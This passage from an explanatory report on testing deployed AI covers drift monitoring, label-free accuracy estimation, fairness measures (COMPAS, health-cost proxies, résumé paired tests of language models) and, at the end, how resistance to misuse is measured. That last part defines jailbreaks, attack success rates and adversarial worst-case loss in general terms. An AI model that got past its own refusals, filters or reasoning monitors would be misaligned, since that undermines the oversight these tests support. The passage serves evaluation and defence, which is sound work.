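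Whether the alarm goes off also depends on the reference window. If the operator compares January's patients with July's, it will go off every winter. Comparing each month with the one before avoids this but can miss gradual drift, because each month closely resembles the last even when the total change over two years is large.

Many monitoring tools use a significance test instead of a fixed level. They calculate how probable a difference at least this large would be if nothing had changed, and raise an alarm when that probability is small. With enough data, almost any real difference sets off the alarm. Suppose the share of women among a model's users rises from 50% to 50.5%. With 1,000 users in each window, the difference is about a fifth of a standard error, which could easily be due to chance. With a million in each window, it is seven standard errors, and the tool raises an alarm. The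 change is real but far too small to matter for most purposes, and its PSI is only 0.0001.

A fixed PSI threshold has the opposite weakness. With ten equally full bands and only 100 cases in each window, chance alone produces a PSI of about 0.18 on average, so a small clinic would keep getting warnings when nothing had changed. A sensible alarm therefore requires a difference that is both too large to be chance and large enough to matter. The operator can judge whether a difference matters only by knowing which features the model relies on.

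### Estimating accuracy from the model's outputs

Researchers have also tried to estimate accuracy without labels (the right answer for each case). Most classifiers give a probability for every possible answer, and the highest is the model's confidence. If the model is well calibrated, it is right on 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%, so its average confidence equals its accuracy. Calibration often fails under distribution shift, however, so researchers have developed corrections. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas for several of them.

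The simplest, difference of confidences, assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence:

estimated accuracy = old accuracy − (old average confidence − new average confidence)

One way to estimate a model's accuracy in use is to subtract the fall in its average confidence from its accuracy on labelled test data. If a model had 90% accuracy and 94% average confidence on the test data, and its average confidence drops to 88% in use, the estimate is 84%. Average thresholded confidence instead uses the labelled test data to find a confidence cut-off. If the model was right on 90% of the test cases, the tester sets the cut-off so that 90% of all the test cases lie above it. The estimated accuracy is then the share of new cases above that cut-off.

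A model can also be confident and wrong in a way that is visible only across many cases. If an animal classifier starts calling nearly everything a dog, its confidence may stay high while its answers become less varied. Deng and colleagues therefore combine confidence with dispersity, which is how widely the answers spread over the possible classes. They prefer to measure both with the nuclear norm, which is calculated from the table of all the model's output probabilities and is high when the model is confident and also uses many classes.

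Another approach compares models with each other. When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, and researchers have found that the rate of agreement between models tends to follow nearly the same line as their accuracy. Because measuring agreement requires no labels, a tester can fit that line on unlabelled data and use it to predict accuracy. The method requires several models for the same task, which a hospital that has bought only one product does not have.

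In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by a method's score and by true accuracy, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the method put the models in the right order, and a negative correlation means it tended to put worse models first. They counted a method as effective if its correlation was above 0.7.

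| Dataset and what changes | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C: simulated damage to small photographs | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++: objects against new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| iWildCam: new wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17: tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA: blond men, rare in the training data | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
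| CheXpert: chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods did well on simulated damage, which most earlier evaluations had used, and much worse on many natural shifts. They were weakest on groups for whom a shortcut gives the wrong answer. In CelebA, a collection of face photographs, most blond people in the training data are women. Models learn to use sex as a shortcut for hair colour, then confidently label blond men as not blond. To check whether the small size of such groups was the problem, the team applied five of the methods to single categories of PACS, which involve no strong shortcut. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, so the shortcut is more likely to be the cause than group size.

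No method is clearly best. Deng and colleagues found the nuclear norm the most reliable, but in ODP-Bench it was effective on only 7 of the 29 datasets, while agreement was effective on 20. This may be partly because the tasks differ. ODP-Bench ranks many models on one dataset, while one of Deng and colleagues' two main tests follows a single model across many datasets, which is closer to monitoring.

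A method could also rank every model correctly and still overstate each one's accuracy by 20 points. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, measured the error of the estimates directly. Their method uses labelled data to learn which patterns in a model's raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, usually accompany a right answer. On one set of newly collected photographs, average confidence missed the true accuracy by 4.8 points, thresholded confidence by 1.3 and the better version of ALSA by 1.2. On artificially damaged images, thresholded confidence was closer than ALSA, missing by 2.3 points against 4.2.

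### A fall that no unlabelled statistic can show

No improvement can make these methods reliable for every shift, as the following example proves. A model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time, both overall and within a segment that holds 20% of its cases. Then the relation between input and answer reverses in that segment, so every right answer there flips from yes to no or from no to yes. The inputs look exactly as before.

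| | Cases | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment that reverses | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| All other cases | 800 | 720 | 720 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 900 | 740 |

Accuracy has fallen from 90% to 74% because the correct answers have changed. The distribution of inputs, P(x), is the same, and the model still gives each input the same output with the same confidence. The population stability index (PSI) therefore shows no shift, and average confidence, thresholded confidence and the nuclear norm keep their old values. A second model trained on the old data also agrees with the first as often as before. Any other statistic that the operator can calculate from inputs and outputs will also behave as it did before the change.

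Every label-free estimate must therefore be badly wrong in at least one of the two situations. An estimate of 90% is right before the reversal but 16 points too high afterwards. The best compromise, 82%, is 8 points off in both. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced thresholded confidence in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* and concluded more generally that any label-free method depends on assumptions about the kind of shift.

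A complete reversal is extreme, but milder changes of the same kind are common. The lowered threshold for hypertension described earlier is one. Another led the University of Michigan's hospital to turn off its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Staff noticed because the patients had changed too and the model was producing many spurious alerts. If the number of alerts had stayed the same, staff would have had much less evidence of a problem.

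### Assumptions and labelled samples

An operator who can justify an assumption about the shift can learn more about current performance. If it is purely covariate shift, for example, the operator can re-estimate accuracy from the old labelled cases by giving more weight to the kinds of case that have become more common. This works only for kinds of case that the old data contain. Test results from adults alone give no basis for estimating a model's accuracy on children.

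Under label shift, the operator can work out how common each answer has become. In the earlier flu example, 80% of patients with flu and 10% of other patients have a fever. If 11.4% of July's patients are feverish, the share with flu is (0.114 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 2%. A model that reports flu for every feverish patient would be right for about 87% of patients in January, when 30% have flu, and about 90% in July. Yet most of its flu reports in July would be wrong, as calculated earlier. Before choosing what to monitor, the operator has to decide whether overall accuracy or the reliability of a flu report matters more.

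Unlabelled data can't confirm either assumption. It is more dependable to obtain right answers for a random sample of recent cases, for example by having specialists review them. With 100 cases and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is three points, so a drop to 74% would almost certainly be visible. Detecting smaller drops takes many more labels, and measuring accuracy to within two points takes nearly 900. The operator can also label extra cases from segments where a failure would be especially harmful. In the example above, a random sample of 100 would include only about 20 cases from the reversed segment, but the model would get about 18 of them wrong.

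The sample has to be random, but the right answers that become available without deliberate checking seldom are. A bank, for example, sees repayments only from applicants it approved. Doctors' decisions to override a model are useful early evidence, but doctors may be most likely to override outputs that look odd and to accept plausible mistakes.

### Testing repeatedly without constant false alarms

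An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate is meant for a single use. If an operator labels a new sample every week and runs the test on each one for a year, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%, even if the model never gets worse. Each false alarm can lead staff to take the system offline or retrain it unnecessarily.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, build on a test by Podkopaev and Ramdas that allows continuous checking. Before release, the tester uses labelled data to calculate an upper bound on the model's normal error rate. In use, the tester calculates a lower bound on its average error rate since release and updates it as labels arrive. These updates form a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a chosen probability, no matter how often someone looks.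 The alarm goes off when

lower bound on error in use > upper bound on normal error + tolerated increase

If the upper bound and the whole series of lower bounds each have a 2.5% chance of failing, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The guarantee requires independent cases and a limit on how large a single error can be, but no assumption about the kind of shift.

The test can be slow to detect a sudden failure because it averages over the whole time since release. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 26%, and the operator tolerates an increase of five percentage points. The running average takes another 23 weeks to pass 15%, and the margins for uncertainty add to the delay. An operator who needs to detect sudden failures quickly would have to restart the average regularly or use a test designed for recent changes.

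Schirmer and colleagues extend the method to models that keep adjusting themselves after release using unlabelled data. Such models can collapse to almost zero accuracy without any outward sign. Since labels are missing, the team uses the model's uncertainty in place of its errors and counts how many cases exceed a cut-off. The false-alarm guarantee then holds only if, roughly, cases where the model is uncertain but right do not become more common than before release, or enough cases where it is confident but wrong make up for the increase. In the team's experiments, the method detected harmful shifts reliably without raising false alarms. But the guarantee does not cover missed failures. In the reversal example, the model's uncertainty would not change, so the alarm would miss the 16-point fall.

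### What makes monitoring difficult in practice

An operator may need to monitor more than accuracy. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report NIST AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes six categories of monitoring. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

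| Category | What the operator checks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operational | Whether the service and its infrastructure run consistently |
| Human factors | Whether outputs are of high quality and clear to the people using them |
| Security | Whether the system is open to attack or misuse |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws, standards and policies |
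| Large-scale impacts | Whether its wider effects benefit people |

Drift and accuracy fall mainly under functionality, where the workshops and papers identified many of the obstacles already described, including missing or delayed right answers, the difficulty of detecting drift, and the lack of agreed baselines and alarm levels. Some effects also take so long to appear that an operator has to keep records for years.

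Other obstacles are organisational. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know how customers use it, while customers can't see inside the model, and privacy rules or contracts can stop them from sharing logs. Vendors release new versions quickly, which can make a recent baseline useless. Expert reviewers are expensive, and so is checking agents' long tasks. Asking users for feedback is cheaper, but workshop participants warned that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who answer tend to be unhappy, so the answers are not a random sample. Participants also described alarms with no plan for responding to them.

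*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) adopts the six categories for audits and proposes treating each audit as a continuing estimate of the risk that a system is breaking a stated requirement. This fits well with the sequential tests above, but someone first has to state the requirement precisely. Rao and colleagues' report is a catalogue of obstacles described by experts and in papers, so it doesn't show how common each one is.

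About a quarter of US hospitals used AI imaging tools in 2022, with little thorough piloting or monitoring, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025). *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of 39 sources, found only one guideline on the subject, and it offered little advice on measures or statistical methods. A third of the sources were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. It may also be unclear who is responsible for monitoring. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the Epic sepsis model as one of its cases to examine what happens when nobody has clearly assigned or carried out such responsibilities.

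*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) makes a stronger claim, based on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the studies had involved doctors in development and testing, but none described a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was entirely absent. The article names neither the review nor the studies, so readers cannot check how the reviewers chose them. The conclusion also goes further than the finding, because a study of how a team built and tested a system may not describe what the hospital did later.

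A larger review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), supports a more moderate version of this claim. It searched four databases up to February 2026 and included 18 studies or reports. Some monitored systems in live use, but such evidence was limited and came mostly from rich countries and from radiology. The review found monitoring more useful when a hospital had linked it to a way of correcting any problems it found. The review left out regulators' databases and vendors' documents, where some monitoring results may appear.

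Regulatory approval does not fill this gap. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) linked only 34 of the AI devices cleared in the United States by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. According to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 60 of 950 devices authorised by November 2024 had been involved in 182 recalls, most commonly because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so the first months of use deserve particular attention.

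## How is harmful bias measured, and does a fair result stay fair elsewhere?

A system's overall accuracy can hold steady while its errors fall more heavily on some people than on others. Testers check for this by sorting people into groups, usually by race, sex or age, and comparing how often the system is wrong in each group. There are several measures for this comparison, and a system that passes one often fails another.

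### Four measures from one table

Suppose a court uses a program that flags defendants it rates as likely to commit another crime. A tester follows 1,000 people from each of two groups and compares the flags with who went on to commit another crime.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 100 | 40 |
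| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 400 | 760 |

The simplest measure compares selection rates, the share of each group that the program flags. Here they are 50% and 20%. Researchers call equal selection rates demographic parity or statistical parity.

Selection rates don't measure whether the flags were correct. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the program flagged. It is 20% in group A (100 of 500) and 5% in group B (40 of 800). The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the program did not flag, which is 20% in both groups. A system satisfies equalized odds if both error rates are the same in every group.

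A judge may care more about the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who did reoffend, which is 80% in both groups. If the program gives a score instead of a flag, the tester can check whether the score is calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that a calibrated score can still produce unequal PPVs once a court sets a cut-off. This can happen when the people above the cut-off in one group have higher scores than those above it in the other.

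Testers can also report worst-group accuracy, which is 80% here because the program is correct for 80% of group A and 92% of group B. A developer can't improve this figure by making the system worse for group B, although that would narrow the gap. The measure needs many cases from each group. If a system is right 80% of the time in each of 20 groups and the tester has 50 cases per group, the lowest score will be around 70% by chance.

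### Why the measures conflict

In the example, the program has equal PPVs and equal false negative rates, but its false positive rate is four times as high in group A. Chouldechova shows that this follows from arithmetic:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. The program correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the false flags by the share of people who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate.

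With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, group A's base rate of 50% gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. Group B's base rate of 20% gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. The court can equalise the false positive rates only by letting the PPV or the FNR differ between the groups. If the program raised group B's false positive rate to 20% and still caught 80% of that group's reoffenders, half of its flags in the group would be wrong. If it lowered group A's rate to 5% and kept the PPV at 80%, it would miss 80% of that group's reoffenders.

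No program can have both equal positive predictive values and equal error rates across groups unless the groups' base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). With the same two exceptions, a calibrated score cannot give the two groups equal average scores both among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders.

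### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict was behind a well-known argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts every score above "low" as a prediction of rearrest and gives the results by race.

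| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants because those who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, rejected this conclusion. equivant, which now sells Northpointe's products, argues for predictive parity in its *Response to ProPublica*, and the last row of the table roughly supports it.

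Outside researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp joined the dispute in 2016. Their paper, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, found that Black and white defendants with the same COMPAS rating were rearrested at similar rates. Among people rated low risk, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants were rearrested; among people rated high risk, 73% and 75% were. They argue that any racial difference in rearrest rates reflects defendants' behaviour and the justice system, and is not evidence of bias in the tool. They also worry that a mistaken charge of bias would push courts back to unaided judgment, which predicts reoffending less accurately.

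Flores and colleagues also objected to ProPublica's method, including its decision to combine medium and high scores. That decision does not explain the result, because when ProPublica counted only high scores, Black defendants who were not rearrested were three times as likely as white ones to have been wrongly rated high risk. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, corrected a mistake in ProPublica's cut-off for screening dates, lowering the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction also changed the predictive values but had little effect on the error rates, so the gap ProPublica reported remains.

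ProPublica also argued that the scores meant different things for Black and white defendants. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* maintains that Black defendants with higher scores were less risky than comparable white defendants. This evidence is weaker because the statistical test behind it narrowly missed the usual 5% significance threshold, in a sample of more than 10,000 people.

The identity helps show how much of the false positive gap comes from base rates. On ProPublica's counts, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times that for white defendants. The difference in rearrest rates contributes a factor of 1.63, and the lower false negative rate for Black defendants contributes 1.38. Their slightly higher PPV reduces the ratio, with a factor of 0.85. Some imbalance was therefore unavoidable for a tool with equal PPVs, but unequal base rates alone would have produced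 a smaller one.

Vadlamani and colleagues report that an auditing program confirmed both ProPublica's and Northpointe's claims about the tool, because each rested on a different definition of fairness. The choice between definitions depends on what the court does with the score. If a higher-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants, because they get that rating more often. If the rating brings extra support instead, as it does with some other risk tools, a false positive may do no harm.

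### Measuring the wrong thing

Both sides also used rearrest to measure reoffending, although the court wants to know about crime. Arrests depend partly on where police look. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite research in Seattle which found that concentrating police in certain areas led to more arrests of Black than of white people for delivering drugs. "Label bias" is their term for this kind of systematic error in the recorded outcome.

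Label bias can make extra information harmful. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there was more likely to lead to an arrest. A model trained to predict arrests will still give that person the higher score, because they are more likely to be arrested again. Leaving out the neighbourhood then makes the model worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues confirmed this using data on 25,918 felony arrests, but only under some assumed relationships between neighbourhood and crime. They had to simulate the crimes because nobody has a record of the undetected ones.

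In health care, researchers could compare the recorded outcome with the real one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program predicted each patient's future health costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. At the hospital studied, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically, and doctors considered whether to enroll those above the 55th.

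The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The program predicted costs well, but costs were a poor measure of need. In the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than white patients in an average year, yet their care cost only 12% more. They made fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the gap in spending to unequal access to care.

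Some health care programs use cost as a stand-in for illness. Comparing such a program's errors across groups cannot reveal the resulting bias if the tester also treats cost as the right answer. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025), one such program predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. The false positives and false negatives in this kind of test would be errors in predicted cost. Equalising them across groups could still leave sick patients without help, because the test does not record who was sick.

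Two papers differ on whether a check of construct validity would have caught the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional study would have approved cost as a reliable measure of how much care people use. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, treat the same case as a failure that a construct validity check should expose. The result depends on what the evaluator thinks the score stands for. Cost is a sound measure of how much care people use, but hospitals were using the score to judge how much care people need, which cost measures with bias.

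If the records contain several outcomes that a model could be trained to predict, a developer can compare them before training. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* compared total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions, and reports that 1,024 patient records were enough for its method to identify the least biased target. For some targets, the records contain no alternative. Mukundan and colleagues note that employers, like the bank described earlier, mostly see outcomes for the people they accepted.

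### Fairness at a second site

Even with the right target, equal results on the test data can become unequal elsewhere. Suppose a skin model correctly identifies 95% of cases of easy conditions and 70% of cases of hard ones, whatever the patient's age. At the first clinic, hard conditions make up 20% of cases among both younger and older patients, so accuracy is 90% in each group. At a second clinic, they make up 60% of older patients' cases but still 20% of younger patients'. Accuracy for older patients falls to 80%, ten points below that for younger patients, although the model is as accurate on each condition as before.

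The same shift can also change one fairness measure but not another. Suppose a test has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20% in both groups, and half of each group has the disease. Its PPV is 89% in both groups. At a new hospital, only 10% of one group has the disease. If this is purely label shift, as in the earlier flu example, both error rates stay equal across the groups, but the PPV drops to 47% in that group and stays at 89% in the other. A hospital that checked only error rates would miss this gap.

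In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 12,024 American cases to recognise 26 common skin conditions and an "other" category from photographs and patient information. They repeated the training ten times to allow for random variation and counted an answer as right if the correct condition was among the first three guesses. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on new American cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

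The team then looked for the source of the change. The Colombian patients were somewhat older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40, and three medical conditions differed significantly in frequency even after adjusting for age and sex. The photographs also differed. Among older women with one group of skin growths, for example, the typical case had five images in Colombia and three in the United States. So much changed at once that none of the known conditions under which fairness carries over were met. Equal error rates, for instance, carry over when people from the same group with the same diagnosis produce similar inputs at both sites.

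A second experiment shows that reducing a model's bias in one setting can increase it in another. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on general intensive care units to predict which patients would stay longer than three days, and tested it on cardiac units in the same hospital system. The accuracy gap between age groups was about seven points in both places, but its direction reversed. The model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units, and more accurate for them in the cardiac units. The team adjusted the model's outputs to equalise error rates by age in the general units, which cut the accuracy gap there to 0.8 points. In the cardiac units, the gap grew to 11.4 points because the adjustment corrected for a pattern that did not exist there.

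These two medical cases show that a fairness result from one site may not hold at another, but not how often that happens. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a system will run. For checks after release, Vadlamani and colleagues point to conformal fairness, a statistical audit method that does not assume that cases in use are independent draws from one unchanging source. The operator needs to know each person's group and, to compare error rates, the correct answers, which label-free monitoring cannot supply.

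### Changing only the name

Many uses of language models have no record of correct decisions to test against. In hiring, for example, nobody knows which rejected applicants would have done the job well. Testers can instead run a paired test, giving the model the same text twice and changing only a name, a pronoun or a stated group. Economists had already used this design on human employers, most famously in Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2003 field experiment with identical résumés under different names.

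Testers usually report bias as a difference in rates. If a model recommends an interview for 460 of 1,000 résumés with typically Black names and for 400 of the same résumés with typically white names, the gap is six percentage points. An average gap can hide effects that cancel out. If changing the name flips 50 decisions in favour of one group and 50 in favour of the other, the gap is zero, although 100 outcomes depended on the name. Testers should therefore also count the decisions that flip, and compare that number with how many flip when they run each résumé twice unchanged.

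In early paired tests of language models, two teams in 2023 found that a simple instruction not to discriminate largely removed racial and gender bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this held when the prompt looked more like a real employer's. They used real résumés from information technology and told each model to act as a screening agent. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the main results average over all four.

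In the simple version of Karvonen and Marks's test, four open models showed racial gaps in interview rates of less than two percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer just yes or no. The largest gap in the study's main results was 12 points.

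Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but when they removed it, the commercial models still showed gaps of similar size. Details about General Motors and Palantir produced bias in the same direction, so the cause is still unclear.

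Small changes to the task removed the bias or brought it back. When the commercial models wrote brief reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender. For the selective version, the team had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. If a model rejects almost all candidates, both versions of a résumé get the same answer, and a paired test can't detect a preference that would matter under a less strict rule.

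Removing names from résumés would not solve the problem. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, the open models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges were broadly comparable in standing and location, though they may indicate more about a candidate than race.

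The team had more success editing the models' internal computation. For each layer of a model, they averaged the numbers it produced for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction that represents race. They did the same for gender. While the model read a résumé, they shifted its internal values along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. This brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every case and usually below one. General ability, measured on a broad knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, which an employer using a commercial service does not normally have.

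The study covers only two races, two genders and résumés from one field, and it tested models from 2024 and 2025 that their developers have since replaced. Most of its prompts lacked a detailed job description. Karvonen and Marks report that an earlier, larger study that did include descriptions and locations found gaps of only one to two points. Their own figures are therefore not a reliable estimate of bias in hiring today. Their finding about testing applies more generally. A model that looked fair in a simple prompt did not stay fair when ordinary details changed, much like the skin model in Colombia.

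### When equal treatment is the wrong standard

A paired test counts any difference between groups as bias, but some differences are appropriate. A medical chatbot should consider pregnancy when a young woman describes abdominal pain, and not when a man does. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) warns that standard fairness measures can cause harm in medicine if testers ignore differences in patient populations and in the consequences of errors. Equal selection rates are a poor goal for a breast cancer test used on both sexes, because the disease is far more common in women.

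COMPAS is an example from outside medicine. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high risk were arrested again within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. A judge who interpreted the rating the same way for both sexes would overestimate the danger from women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. Ignoring sex made the score less fair by the calibration standard, and correcting this would require treating men and women differently.

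Equal treatment can also preserve an existing disadvantage. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that equal selection rates and equal error rates do not account for health equity or the social conditions that affect health. The health care program treated patients with equal predicted costs equally, and the result was worse for Black patients because they had received less care for the same illness in the past.

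Because of these objections, a standard has to be justified for each use, but they don't excuse every gap. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates suitable for hiring or university admissions, where law or policy may call for them, but hard to defend for predicting crime. Where the law allows it, an employer might also decide to favour an under-represented group and defend that choice in public. The preference that Karvonen and Marks found is harder to defend in this way, because the models were prompted not to discriminate and whether a candidate benefited depended on details such as the company description and whether the model had to explain its answer.

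## How is resistance to misuse measured?

Ordinary details in a hiring prompt changed the models' decisions by accident. Someone who wants to misuse a model changes the prompt on purpose and keeps trying until something works, so worst-case performance matters more than average performance.

### The largest loss over all allowed changes

The classic version of this problem concerns image classifiers. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey, define adversarial vulnerability as a model's susceptibility to inputs that someone has carefully crafted to cause wrong or harmful behaviour. Adversarial robustness is resistance to such inputs. The usual measure is the largest loss over all the changes an attacker may make:

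worst-case loss = max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ), y)

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and f is the model. δ is a change to the pixels, and Δ is the set of allowed changes. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Δ is often limited to changes of at most 8 steps per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, which most people would not notice. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every allowed change.

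Testers cannot check every possible change to an input. An image of 1,000 pixels would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ versions even if each pixel could only become 8 steps lighter or darker. Testers therefore search for a harmful change. Those with access to the model's internals can calculate which changes raise the loss fastest, while those without it can only send inputs and study the outputs. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove the model safe, because a better search might succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

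The formula suits small changes to images because the limit is a number and the right answer stays the same within it, as when a few pixels change slightly in a picture of a cat. Requests to a language model lack both properties. A user may change every word, the language or the stated purpose, so there is no natural way to define Δ. A new purpose can also change the right response, since a question about lethal doses may deserve an answer when a nurse asks it. Testers of language models therefore measure how often, or with how little effort, a limited search succeeds.

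### Counting successful attempts

A misuse test starts with a list of requests that the model should refuse. Testers make each request directly, then try again using jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Those safeguards include training the model to refuse, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitors that check its reasoning. A person or another language model then grades whether each response gave the prohibited help. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

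The measured success rate depends on whether testers count attempts, requests or techniques. Suppose they try 100 prohibited requests ten times each and succeed 30 times. The success rate per attempt is 3%. The share of requests that succeeded at least once is 30% if the successes came from 30 different requests, but 3% if they all came from the same three. Some testers count techniques, known as jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cyber attacks.

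MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* proposes another measure, the "Resilience Gap", which is the difference between a model's safety on ordinary prompts and its safety under attack. Like the drop in accuracy described earlier, the gap is easy to misread, because a model that answers every harmful request when asked plainly has a gap of zero despite being unsafe.

Most tests also ignore how serious each success is. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. In such a rate, an insulting joke counts the same as a workable plan for an attack. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

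### Wrong grades and useless answers

Graders' mistakes matter most when true successes are rare. Suppose attackers succeed in 100 of 10,000 attempts, a rate of 1%. A grader that recognises 90% of successes but also marks 2% of failures as successes will report 90 real successes and 198 false ones, for a rate of 2.9%. If the developer then makes the model ten times harder to misuse, the true rate falls to 0.1%, but the reported rate falls only to 2.1% because most of the reported successes are false.

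Testers can correct for this if experts grade a random sample of the same responses:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

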